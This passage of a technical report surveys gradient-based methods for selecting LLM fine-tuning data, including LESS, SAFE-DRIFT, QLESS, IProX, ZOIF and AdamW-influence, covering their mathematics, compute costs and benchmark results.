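Only TyDiQA shows a clear and consistent gain, averaging 3.1 points. This gain can't be attributed entirely to preference weighting, because PRISM also uses bad responses and the inverse Hessian. IF-Guide, an influence-function method that weights target examples equally, gained 1.2 points over LESS on the same benchmark.

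PRISM did better at finding harmful data. Lin and colleagues mixed harmful examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical answers, into fine-tuning data, removed the examples that each method ranked as most harmful, and retrained. Across 20 combinations of model and data, the retrained models gave dishonest answers an average of 53.1% of the time with PRISM, 55.2% with IF-Guide, 56.9% with random removal and 57.2% with LESS. Each combination had only one run. In eight of the combinations, they also tried PRISM without the preference weights, and it ranked the harmful examples less accurately every time.

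### Limiting damage to other abilities

A validation set for one task doesn't measure what the model might lose elsewhere. Jung and colleagues' method, SAFE-DRIFT, adds reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after an update. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

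Drift is already at its minimum before the update, so its slope there is zero and a first-order estimate would predict no drift at all. Jung and colleagues therefore use the second-order term, which depends on the Fisher information matrix $F$. This matrix describes how sensitive the model's outputs on the reference prompts are to each direction of parameter change. With $g$ as the target gradient, they look for the update $\Delta$ that solves

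$$\max_\Delta\; -g\cdot\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\rho,\quad \|\Delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the drift allowance and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the update. When both limits are active, the best update is proportional to $-(F+\alpha I)^{-1}g$, where $\alpha$ depends on the limits. This shrinks the update in directions that strongly affect the reference outputs. Without a drift limit, the update follows only the target gradient, which is the principle behind LESS.

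In the two-parameter model, suppose $F$ is diag(9, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1. The target gradient (2, 1) becomes (0.2, 1), so the best update is almost entirely along the second parameter. SAFE-DRIFT then picks examples one at a time so that their average step comes close to this update. The two candidates with the highest inner products, A and C, have an average gradient of (1.15, 0.25), which mostly changes the first parameter, the sensitive one. The gradients of A and B average (0, 0.75), which is much closer to the direction of the best update.

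Jung and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2 models with 7 billion parameters, using three seeds. The table gives changes in points from the model before fine-tuning, for three of their four settings. StereoSet measures stereotyping, and the smallest change in its score is best.

| Target and reference | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: Python coding (HumanEval) | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
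| Reference: StereoSet | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Target: medical questions (MedQA) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Reference: TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Target: following instructions (IFEval) | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| Reference: MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the medical setting, SAFE-DRIFT roughly halved both the gain on MedQA and the loss on TruthfulQA compared with random selection. A shorter training run might do the same, so the result may only reflect a model that changed less. The StereoSet advantage is uncertain because the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.7 for both LESS and SAFE-DRIFT. In the coding setting, however, SAFE-DRIFT also gained more and drifted less than runs that mixed reference examples into the training data, a common way to prevent forgetting.

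KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from improvements. In the fourth setting, fine-tuning on emotional-support dialogues also improved maths and general knowledge, so there was little damage to prevent. The method protects only what the reference prompts cover, and Jung and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of prompts can underestimate drift.

### What the validation set can't reveal

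The target task has the same coverage problem. Lin and colleagues note that if the target examples leave out part of the desired behaviour, selection may favour only the part they include. Benchmark experiments rarely test this because the validation and test questions usually come from the same source. In the LESS experiments, the validation examples also appeared in the test prompts as worked examples, which resembles a real application only if users will include the same examples in their prompts.

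Using only a few validation examples also risks fitting them too closely. When Xia and colleagues trained Mistral-7B directly on the nine TyDiQA validation examples, its test score fell from 49.6 to 45.4. Selecting training examples from a large pool fits the validation set more mildly, and with LESS the score rose to 60.3. But they also used the same nine examples to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so each question counted for 11% of that decision. They acknowledge that this could bias the test results, though they saw no effect on the comparison between methods.

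Chang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. Developers could hold back some validation examples to check whether a selection has fitted the rest too closely, but they can't do this with only one example per language. Held-back examples from the same source would still not reveal a mismatch between the validation set and the questions users ask.

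## Computing scores for a large pool of examples

Scoring a candidate example requires computing its gradient, and in a large pool these gradients account for almost all of the computation. They do not depend on the validation set, so LESS computes them once, stores a compressed copy of each, and reuses the copies for any number of target tasks by comparing them with each task's validation gradients.

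### The steps of LESS

For Llama-2-7B and the pool of 270,679 examples, Xia and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. Save a checkpoint and the Adam state after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute a separate gradient for every candidate and turn it into the update that Adam would make.
3. Multiply each update by a random matrix, which shortens it from 135 million numbers to 8,192, and store the result.
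4. For each target task, compute plain gradients for the validation examples at the same checkpoints, shorten them with the same matrix, and average them within each subtask.
5. Take the cosine between each candidate's vector and each subtask's average, then add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. The candidate's score is its highest total for any subtask.
6. Select the top 5% and train on them.

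In the example commands that Xia and colleagues released with their code, the last of the four checkpoints has only 6% of the total weight. It has little effect on the scores but takes a quarter of the gradient computation. Dropping it would probably change few selections, although the published comparison is only between using one checkpoint and using all four.

### Where the time goes

Computing the 1.08 million candidate gradients in step 2 takes the 48 GPU-hours mentioned earlier, at about six gradients per second. The warm-up run probably adds about six hours, since Min and colleagues measured 54 hours for both together.

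The comparison in step 5 takes less than a minute. For MMLU, which has 57 subjects, it requires about 62 million cosine similarities between vectors of 8,192 numbers, which is little work for a GPU.

The time needed to compute gradients and the space needed to store them both grow in proportion to the number of examples. Ten million examples of similar length would take about 1,770 GPU-hours, or 74 days on one A100.

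LESS does not save computation if a developer wants only one model. Scoring alone takes as many example gradients as four epochs of training on the full pool, and the warm-up and final runs add another 10%. The extra computation is worthwhile if the selected data produce a better model, or if many training runs share the same scores. Using a much smaller model for scoring can also make LESS worthwhile.

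### Shortening gradients with random projection

At two bytes per number, one LoRA gradient takes up 270 MB, and all 1.08 million would take up 292 terabytes. Gradients for the full 7 billion parameters would need about 15 petabytes. After projection, each gradient takes 16 KB, and the total is

$$270{,}679 \times 4 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 17.7 \text{ GB}$$

which matches the figure that Xia and colleagues report.

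Each of the 8,192 numbers is a sum of all the gradient's entries, with a random plus or minus sign on each entry. Each number uses the same signs for every candidate and validation gradient. In the two-parameter example, the validation gradient is (2, 1) and candidate A's gradient is (1, 0.5). If both signs are plus, the sums are 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5. If the second sign is minus, the sums are 1 and 0.5, and their product is 0.5. The other two sign patterns give the same two products, so the average over all patterns is 2.5, which is the inner product of the two gradients. For B, with gradient (−1, 1), the products are 0 and −2, and their average is −1, which is also the inner product of B's gradient and the validation gradient.

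This works because a product of two sums contains terms that pair different parameters, and these terms tend to cancel because they are positive as often as negative. With a limited number of random patterns, they don't cancel completely. For two gradients with a small cosine, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values kept, which gives 0.011 for 8,192 values and 0.031 for 1,024. The error does not depend on how many entries the original gradients have, so 8,192 values would work equally well for a larger model.

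An error of 0.011 matters only for candidates with similar scores. Suppose two candidates have true cosines of 0.10 and 0.08 and their errors are independent. Projecting to 8,192 numbers puts them in the wrong order about 10% of the time, compared with about 33% for 1,024 numbers.

### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

The table shows average benchmark scores for Llama-2-7B after training on the selected 5%. Random selection averages 46.0.

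| Shortcut | Cheaper setting | More expensive setting |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up run | No warm-up: 46.2 | 5% of the pool: 49.3 |
| Short warm-up run | 5% of the pool: 49.3 | Full pool: 50.5 |
| Fewer checkpoints | One: 47.8 | Four: 49.3 |
| Shorter projected gradients | 1,024 numbers: 48.4 | 8,192 numbers: 49.7 |

Skipping the warm-up run is the least worthwhile shortcut, since it saves only a few hours. Xia and colleagues also scored the pool with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model already tuned on other instruction data, and the average was again 46.2. General instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to replace training on the pool itself. The gains shrink quickly once the warm-up run uses more than 5% of the pool. Using 25% takes five times as long and raises the average to 49.9.

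Using one checkpoint saves 36 of the 48 hours but loses 1.5 points, almost half the gain over random selection. One checkpoint may not always be worse, because GIST did better with one than with four on Llama-3.2-3B.

The effect of a shorter projection is less certain. The runs that tested it used a warm-up on the full pool and only one random seed. With 8,192 values they averaged 49.7, but the same settings averaged 50.5 in the warm-up comparison. Because nominally identical experiments differed by 0.8 points, the 1.3-point drop with the shortest projection is hard to interpret. Still, the averages rise steadily from 48.4 to 48.8, 49.2 and 49.7 as the number of values doubles, so a shorter projection probably does lower scores slightly.

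### Scoring with a different model

Gradients from a small model take less computation, and the resulting scores may still work for a larger one. The first-order estimate suggests that both models will rank the candidates in the same order if the inner products between examples are roughly the same in both.

Xia and colleagues used the scores from Llama-2-7B to select training data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

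| Trained model | Random 5% | Scored by Llama-2-7B | Scored by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The borrowed scores worked at least as well as the models' own. For Llama-2-13B on TyDiQA they were clearly better, at 57.5 against 54.6, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.3. Borrowing scores can therefore save compute, but the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that selection works by predicting how each example changes one particular model. If that were so, the model's own gradients should have an advantage. The scores may instead be useful because they capture something many models share, such as which examples call for the same kind of reasoning as the target task.

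Selecting training data for Llama with models from Pythia, an older open family, failed. Xia and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters to select TyDiQA training data for Llama-2-7B, which then scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 respectively. It scored 52.7 with randomly selected data and 56.2 with data selected using Llama-2-7B itself.

Transfer worked better within the Pythia family. Selecting data with the 1-billion-parameter model raised the average TyDiQA score of five models of different sizes from 12.4 to 17.9. Selecting with the 14-million-parameter model gave an average of only 13.3 and did no better than random selection for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, though Xia and colleagues also call the 14-million-parameter model an effective selector. Each result comes from a single seed.

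*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested small scorers more broadly. The scorers selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 to train Llama-2-7B for five target tasks. SmolLM and SmolLM2 each have 135 million parameters, about as many as LoRA adds to Llama-2-7B. Both matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, and sometimes beat selection by Llama-2-7B itself. Pythia-160M, which is slightly larger, was no better than random on several tasks.

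Neither a scorer's size nor the amount of its pretraining therefore determines whether it works. SmolLM2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and SmolLM on 600 billion, yet neither was consistently the better selector. Nayak and colleagues conclude that choosing a proxy needs more study. For now, a developer can only test a scorer by training on a small selection and comparing the result with training on a random one. Matching random selection is weak evidence that a scorer works, especially at larger budgets, where random selection did well in their experiments.

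### Building a proxy from the target model

One can compress the model that will be trained instead of looking for a suitable small model. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called IProX, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two matrices with an inner dimension of 1,024 contain half as many parameters.

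The usual way to choose the thin matrices keeps the compressed weights as close as possible to the originals. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well, but the ranking of training examples by influence deteriorated much sooner. IProX therefore measures the compression error differently. Let $E$ be the change in a layer's weights, $h(z)$ the layer's input for example $z$, and $\delta(z)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. To first order, the compression changes the loss on that example by $\delta(z)^\top E\,h(z)$, and IProX minimizes the average square of this quantity:

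$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\delta(z)^\top E\,h(z))^2\big]$$

Errors therefore matter most where inputs are large and the loss is sensitive. A short second stage trains the proxy to match the original model's gradients, while a penalty keeps its output probabilities close to the original's.

Chen and colleagues used raw-gradient scores to select 5% of Dolly and compared their proxies with ready-made small models. The table gives average benchmark scores after training and, in brackets, the scorer's size in billions of parameters.

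| Trained model | Scored by itself | Ready-made small model | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.3 (1) | 47.5 (1.3) | 49.0 (2.5) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1) | 45.7 (1.6) | 47.1 (3) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7) | 64.2 (1.5) | 65.3 (3.1) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5) | 60.4 (3.3) | 61.6 (5.8) |

The smallest proxy is smaller than the ready-made model only for Qwen3-4B, where its 0.4-point lead could easily be noise. The 1.4-point lead on Qwen2-7B required a proxy more than twice the size of the ready-made model. The larger proxies do better, but three of the four outperform the model they imitate. So, as with the transfer results, a better benchmark score can't be evidence that a proxy reproduces the original scores more faithfully.

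For Llama-3.2-3B, scoring on one GH200 GPU took about 90 minutes with the full model and about 40 with the ready-made 1-billion-parameter model. The compressed proxies took 43 to 51 minutes, including the time to build them. Compression can't go much further, because the embedding and output layers need to stay intact and quality drops sharply when the inner dimension falls below about 10% of the original.

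### Storing fewer bits per number

A developer can also shrink the gradient store by rounding its numbers. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) keeps all 8,192 numbers in each vector but reduces each number from 16 bits to 8, 4, 2 or 1. It divides every vector by its largest absolute entry and rounds the results to evenly spaced levels. With one bit, only the sign remains, and the store shrinks from 16.54 GB to 1.03 GB. The 16.54 GB figure probably describes the same store as the 17.7 GB of LESS, but in units of 2³⁰ bytes.

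| Average benchmark score | Random 5% | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.9 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 70.7 |

Llama-2-7B provides the most useful test because selection with 16 bits gained almost 4 points there, so rounding could have caused a large loss. Rounding to one bit preserved the entire gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lost 0.6 points of a 0.9-point gain, but the standard deviations were 0.4 to 0.7, so the loss may be noise.

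Single bits work well because keeping only the signs shrinks all small cosines by about the same factor on average, which preserves their order. Each projected number is a sum of millions of terms, so the numbers are roughly normally distributed unless a few gradient entries dominate. For normally distributed vectors with cosine $c$, the cosine between their signs is on average $(2/\pi)\arcsin c$, or about $0.64c$ when $c$ is small. The random error stays at about 0.011, so it grows by about half relative to the signal. The resulting accuracy is equivalent to keeping about 3,300 numbers at full precision, which would take more than six times the space.

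Two bits can do worse than one because they allow only the levels −1, 0 and 1, and every number whose absolute value is less than half of the largest becomes zero. Among 8,192 normally distributed numbers, about 95% become zero. Ananta and colleagues noticed the many zeros and tried scaling by the average absolute value instead of the largest, which raised the two-bit result for Llama-2-7B from 47.3 to 48.1.

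QLESS reduces storage but not the 48 hours of gradient computation. Storage was not the main problem here, since the 17.7 GB store already fits on a laptop. Rounding becomes important for larger pools, where it would reduce the store for ten million examples from 655 GB to 41 GB.

### Reusing gradients from an earlier checkpoint

LESS computes new candidate gradients at every checkpoint, although neighbouring checkpoints may give similar results. Su and colleagues tested this on a pool of 10,000 examples by combining candidate gradients from step 80 of a warm-up run with validation gradients from step 120, which take little time to recompute. Across seven combinations of model, pool and target, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with fully recomputed scores. But the top 10% chosen with the older gradients left out 10% to 22% of the examples in the recomputed top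 10%, because small changes in score can move examples near the cutoff into or out of the selection.

Their method, Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS), ranks the pool by scores from the old gradients and recomputes gradients only for the top 30%. It then fits a line from old to new scores on these candidates and uses it to adjust the scores of the rest. In all seven settings, this selected the same top 1,000 examples as full recomputation. The method works as long as no example moves from outside the top 30% into the top 10% between the two checkpoints.

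For Qwen3-4B, the time to compute candidate gradients fell from 3,936 to 1,087 seconds. With validation gradients and selection included, each round after the first was 3.4 times as fast. The first round still needs a gradient for every candidate, so the whole process is only 1.5 times as fast with two rounds and 2.3 times as fast with five.

For a LESS score with four checkpoints, Su and colleagues needed 1.9 gradients per candidate instead of four, and the selected examples agreed 99.9% with those from full recomputation. If this also held for the pool of 270,679 examples, the time required would fall from 48 hours to about 23. Results were less reliable when the first checkpoint came too early, at step 40, because gradients were still changing quickly. Comparing the old and new scores of the recomputed candidates can help detect a poor selection. In the four cases where CDIS recovered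 less than 95% of the correct selection, the correlation between these scores was below 0.65.

Selecting the highest-scoring examples worked badly in this pool, so Su and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with a different rule, which required equal numbers of examples from GSM8K and Dolly and from each length group. Under this rule, accuracy on GSM8K was 55.3% with full recomputation and 51.0% with CDIS. Most Dolly examples rank outside the top 30% for a maths target, so CDIS used old gradients to choose among them, and 6% to 14% of the selected examples differed between the two methods.

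The 4.3-point loss is about as large as the standard deviation between training runs on identical data, but it is probably real because CDIS was behind in every repeated comparison. Recomputing the top 30% within each group would avoid most of the mismatch. For the GSM8K target, this brought agreement to at least 99%, but Su and colleagues did not train models on those selections.

### Scoring without backpropagation

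Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, in which the model calculates its loss, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes memory. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass altogether.

Their method uses the fact that an inner product with a gradient is a rate of change. If $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ a small number, then

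$$\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot v \approx \frac{\ell(z;\theta+\alpha v)-\ell(z;\theta)}{\alpha}$$

When $v$ is the validation gradient, this is the usual first-order score. In the two-parameter example, moving the parameters by 0.01 × (2, 1) raises A's loss by about 0.025, and dividing by 0.01 gives the inner product of 2.5. Each candidate requires two forward passes and no stored gradient.

The validation gradient must also come from forward passes. For each validation example, ZOIF moves the parameters in 30 random directions, records how the loss changes, and sums the directions, weighted by these changes, to estimate the gradient. The resulting scores have the same kind of error as those from a random projection, with the number of directions in place of the number of stored values. With 30 directions, a cosine would have an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.011 in LESS. Averaging over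 many validation examples reduces this error. ZOIF then adjusts the estimated gradient for curvature, as influence functions do, except in one variant.

On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, scoring the candidates took 13.0 GB of memory and 40 hours, compared with 15.5 GB and 43 hours with ordinary gradients. The memory saving is modest because the model's weights alone take up most of the 13 GB. For Qwen3-0.6B, memory fell from 3.1 to 1.9 GB. The saving should be larger for full fine-tuning of large models, since He and colleagues cite an example in which backpropagation takes 12 times as much memory as a forward pass. Without gradients, estimating the direction for Llama-2-7B takes several hours instead of minutes, so the total time is about the same.

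He et al. selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B. They then averaged the model's accuracy on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard with its F1 score on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find answers in a passage.

| Selection method | Average |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.7 |
| Ordinary gradients, no curvature | 47.9 |
| ZOIF, no curvature | 51.7 |
| ZOIF, diagonal curvature | 52.0 |
| LESS | 51.7 |

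ZOIF matches LESS here, but this is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. Without curvature, it approximates the score in the second row, yet it did 3.8 points better than the exact version. Neither version used a warm-up run or corrected for response length, so the poor result with exact gradients fits the earlier findings from LESS. Errors in ZOIF's estimates may have reduced the harm by making the selection more random, but that wouldn't explain why it also beat random selection. Most of the lead over random selection comes from SQuAD. On MMLU, every method left the model worse than before fine-tuning.

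ZOIF also lacks a reusable store. Its direction $v$ depends on the validation set, so each new target task requires another pass over the whole pool. That could take up to 40 hours for Llama-2-7B, whereas LESS can rank the pool for a new task in under a minute once it has the validation gradients.

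## Later training steps and the accuracy of the estimate

All the scores described so far estimate the effect of a single update. In a real run, hundreds more updates follow, and each starts from parameters that the example has already changed. Part of that change fades because later steps would have made the same improvement anyway, and part lasts to the end. A one-step score can rank examples correctly by their effect on the final loss only if later steps alter each example's effect roughly the same way.

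### How later steps change an example's effect

Suppose a developer replays an SGD run without example $z$ at step $s$. Just after that step, the parameters of the two runs differ by $\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$, which is the part of the update that $z$ had supplied. Both runs then train on the same next batch, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too. If $\delta_t$ is the gap between the parameters and $H_t$ the Hessian of the batch loss, the gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, and the step changes the gap to

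$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this for every remaining step, and taking the inner product with the validation gradient at the end, gives the SGD-influence formula of Hara and colleagues:

$$L(\theta'_T)-L(\theta_T) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla L(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

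Here $\theta_T$ and $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters of the original run and the replay. As before, a positive value means the example helped.

In the one-parameter model from the start of the report, the first copy has a gradient of −1, the second step halves the gap, and the final validation gradient is −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The true effect of removing only the first copy is 0.094, and TracIn's term for that copy's step is 0.5.

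Later steps can also change the ranking, as the two-parameter example shows. Suppose every later batch has the Hessian diag(4, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the gap by 0.6 along the first parameter and by 0.9 along the second. The table gives the inner product of the remaining gap with a final validation gradient of (2, 1), omitting the constant factor of learning rate over batch size.

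| Later steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | −1.00 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

B becomes helpful after two steps, and the ranking has reversed after six. TracIn and LESS omit the product of matrices, which is equivalent to using the first row. They also take the validation gradient from the checkpoint where they score the example, rather than from the end of the run.

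The formula also connects one-step scores to influence functions. If a long run used an example at every step, the example's total effect would be proportional to 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 1/4 along the first parameter and 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 along the second. These two values are the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian, which influence functions use to weight gradients.

In their paper on the single-step removal effect, Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian using the gradients of the individual examples in each batch. Under this approximation, a later example weakens the effect of an earlier one more if their gradients are similar. They give the example of a text about quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it. A LESS score can't capture this because it doesn't depend on which examples come later.

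An example's influence also depends on when the model trains on it. When Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to a 410-million-parameter model during pretraining, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. LESS gives its early checkpoints the most weight, but it doesn't account for the effects of early examples having the most later steps over which to fade. Fine-tuning may follow a different pattern, since the model has already learned most of what it knows.

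### Following the change through Adam

Under SGD, an example affects later steps only through the parameters. Adam also stores part of the example's contribution in its first and second moments. With typical settings, the first moment applies about 65% of a gradient's total contribution to the updates within ten steps. The second moment changes much more slowly and still retains about 65% of an example's contribution after 424 steps, the length of a LESS run.

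AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, follows all three. It is designed for AdamW, so it also includes weight decay, the rule that shrinks the weights. Instead of starting from a change in the parameters, it removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the example from the batch gradient:

$$g_s(\alpha) = g_s - \frac{\alpha}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

A dot over a quantity means the rate at which it changes as $\alpha$ increases from zero. At step $s$, the gradient changes at the rate $\dot g_s = -\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)/|B_s|$, and the moments change with it:

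$$\dot m_s = (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_s, \qquad \dot v_s = 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\odot\dot g_s$$

At later steps the example is no longer in the batch, so the gradient changes only because the parameters have changed, which means $\dot g_t = H_t\dot\theta_t$. The three quantities then develop together:

$$\dot m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t + \beta_1\dot m_{t-1}$$

$$\dot v_t = 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot\dot g_t + \beta_2\dot v_{t-1}$$

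$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t - \eta_t\left(a_t\odot\dot{\hat m}_t - b_t\odot\dot{\hat v}_t\right)$$

The hats mark Adam's bias correction, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. The factor $a_t = 1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$ turns a change in momentum into a change in the step. The factor $b_t = \hat m_t/\big(2\sqrt{\hat v_t}(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2\big)$ accounts for larger second moments making steps smaller.

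Following every example forwards would take a separate calculation for each one, so Deng and colleagues work backwards. They stack the three changes into one vector $Z_t = (\dot\theta_t, \dot m_{t-1}, \dot v_{t-1})$. Because the equations are linear, each step multiplies this vector by a matrix $A_t$. A second matrix, $W_t$, converts a change present just before step $t$ into the resulting change in the final parameters:

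$$Z_{t+1}=A_tZ_t, \qquad W_T = (I\;\;0\;\;0), \qquad W_t = W_{t+1}A_t$$

The calculation starts at the end of the run, where $W_T$ selects the parameters, and updates $W$ one step at a time going backward. For an example used at step $s$, the final parameter change is $W_{s+1}Z_{s+1}$, and the inner product of this change with the final validation gradient is the predicted change in loss. A single backward pass therefore covers every example in the run.

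For the 135 million LoRA parameters that Xia and colleagues trained, $W$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ entries, so Deng and colleagues keep only a small random subset of the parameters. For language models, they repeat the calculation with ten subsets and average the results. Like Wang and colleagues, they approximate the Hessian from example gradients.

### Testing the estimates with replayed runs

Deng and colleagues replayed training runs to measure the effect of removing an example from a single step, then computed the rank correlation between the measured effects and the estimates. For each language model, they tested 50 randomly chosen training examples. They continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text for three epochs. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for one epoch on 512 examples from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and measured its loss on 256 dialogue summaries. All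 the runs in the table used AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for Adam raised the correlation by 74% to 102%. The improvement comes from matching the influence score to the optimizer used in training, since the result reversed for small image classifiers trained with SGD. In one of these tests, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05. The effect was much smaller in the LESS ablation, where the Adam correction added only 0.8 benchmark points. The two results are compatible because a training set of thousands of examples can be nearly as good even if the method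 misjudges many of them.

Even with the right optimizer, the estimates for Llama are weak at the higher rates. If the estimates and true effects are jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.276 means that the method picks the more helpful of two examples about 59% of the time, compared with about 74% for a correlation of 0.665.

Typical fine-tuning uses higher learning rates than these, often 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The rates in the Llama runs were probably lower than the table suggests. The schedule raised the rate gradually over 100 steps, but 512 examples in batches of 8 give only 64 steps, so the rate would have reached about 63% of its nominal value. LESS used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, about five times the highest rate reached in the Llama runs, and a LESS run is more than six times as long. If the error keeps growing with learning rate and run length, estimates for a run like that could be worse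 than 0.276.

Some of the error may come from using only a subset of the parameters, but the test doesn't separate this effect from those of the other approximations. Deng and colleagues didn't compare LESS scores with the replays, so the SGD-influence column doesn't show how accurate LESS is. SGD-influence includes the later steps, which LESS ignores, but wrongly assumes SGD instead of the Adam update that LESS uses.

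### Why longer runs and higher rates increase the error

AdamW-influence treats each later step as a linear function of the small change it receives. The error at each step grows with the learning rate, and errors accumulate over the remaining steps. In the GPT-2 runs, adding steps reduced the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. With text blocks of 256 tokens and a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, increasing the number of steps from 48 to 96 reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. The longer runs also used twice as much data.

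Deng and colleagues also compared examples from the same batch in the image classifiers. For batches near the end of the run, they found nearly perfect correlations at all three learning rates. Estimates of an example's effect only a few steps later can therefore be accurate even when estimates over the full run are not, which is useful for selecting data during training.

Most of the error that remained after matching the optimizer came from predicting the final parameters. Using only the slope of the validation loss to turn the parameter change into a loss change added little. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a proxy for the parameter error of each example, which doesn't require a replay. The error that step $t$ adds to parameter $i$ scales as

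$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \frac{\eta_t\,\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\right)^2$$

The first term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move, which can happen with any optimizer. The second arises because Adam squares the gradients. Both terms grow with the square of the change that the example causes in the parameters, so doubling that change roughly quadruples the error. Data selection looks for examples with large effects, for which these errors are largest.

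The proxy is the sum of these errors over the remaining steps. In four image-classifier settings, each with 4,992 training examples, its rank correlation with the measured error was 0.83 to 0.89. The proxy could help a developer find unreliable scores, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Deng and colleagues did not validate it on language models.

### What a perfect one-step score would miss

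A one-step score may mispredict the next-step effect, and the next-step effect may poorly predict later effects. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, isolate the second source of error by measuring the next-step effect exactly.

Liu and Li started two AdamW runs from the same state, gave them different gradients for one step, and then trained both on the same batches. For two small image networks, they ranked 12 such gradient changes by the largest difference in test loss over the next 12 steps. The exact one-step effect had a rank correlation of 0.55 with this ranking in one network and 0.57 in the other. An estimate that followed the change through the parameters and both of AdamW's moments reached 0.89 and 0.76. Liu and Li changed the gradient of a whole batch and ranked effects by size regardless of direction, so these figures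 don't transfer directly to scores for individual examples. Still, they suggest that even an exact estimate of the next-step effect would leave much of the error in predicting later effects.

In simulations with quadratic losses, Liu and Li examined the three parts of the optimizer's state separately. A change to the parameters had its largest effect on the loss after about 6 steps, a change to the first moment after 16, and a change to the second moment after 26. A one-step score therefore misses most of each effect.

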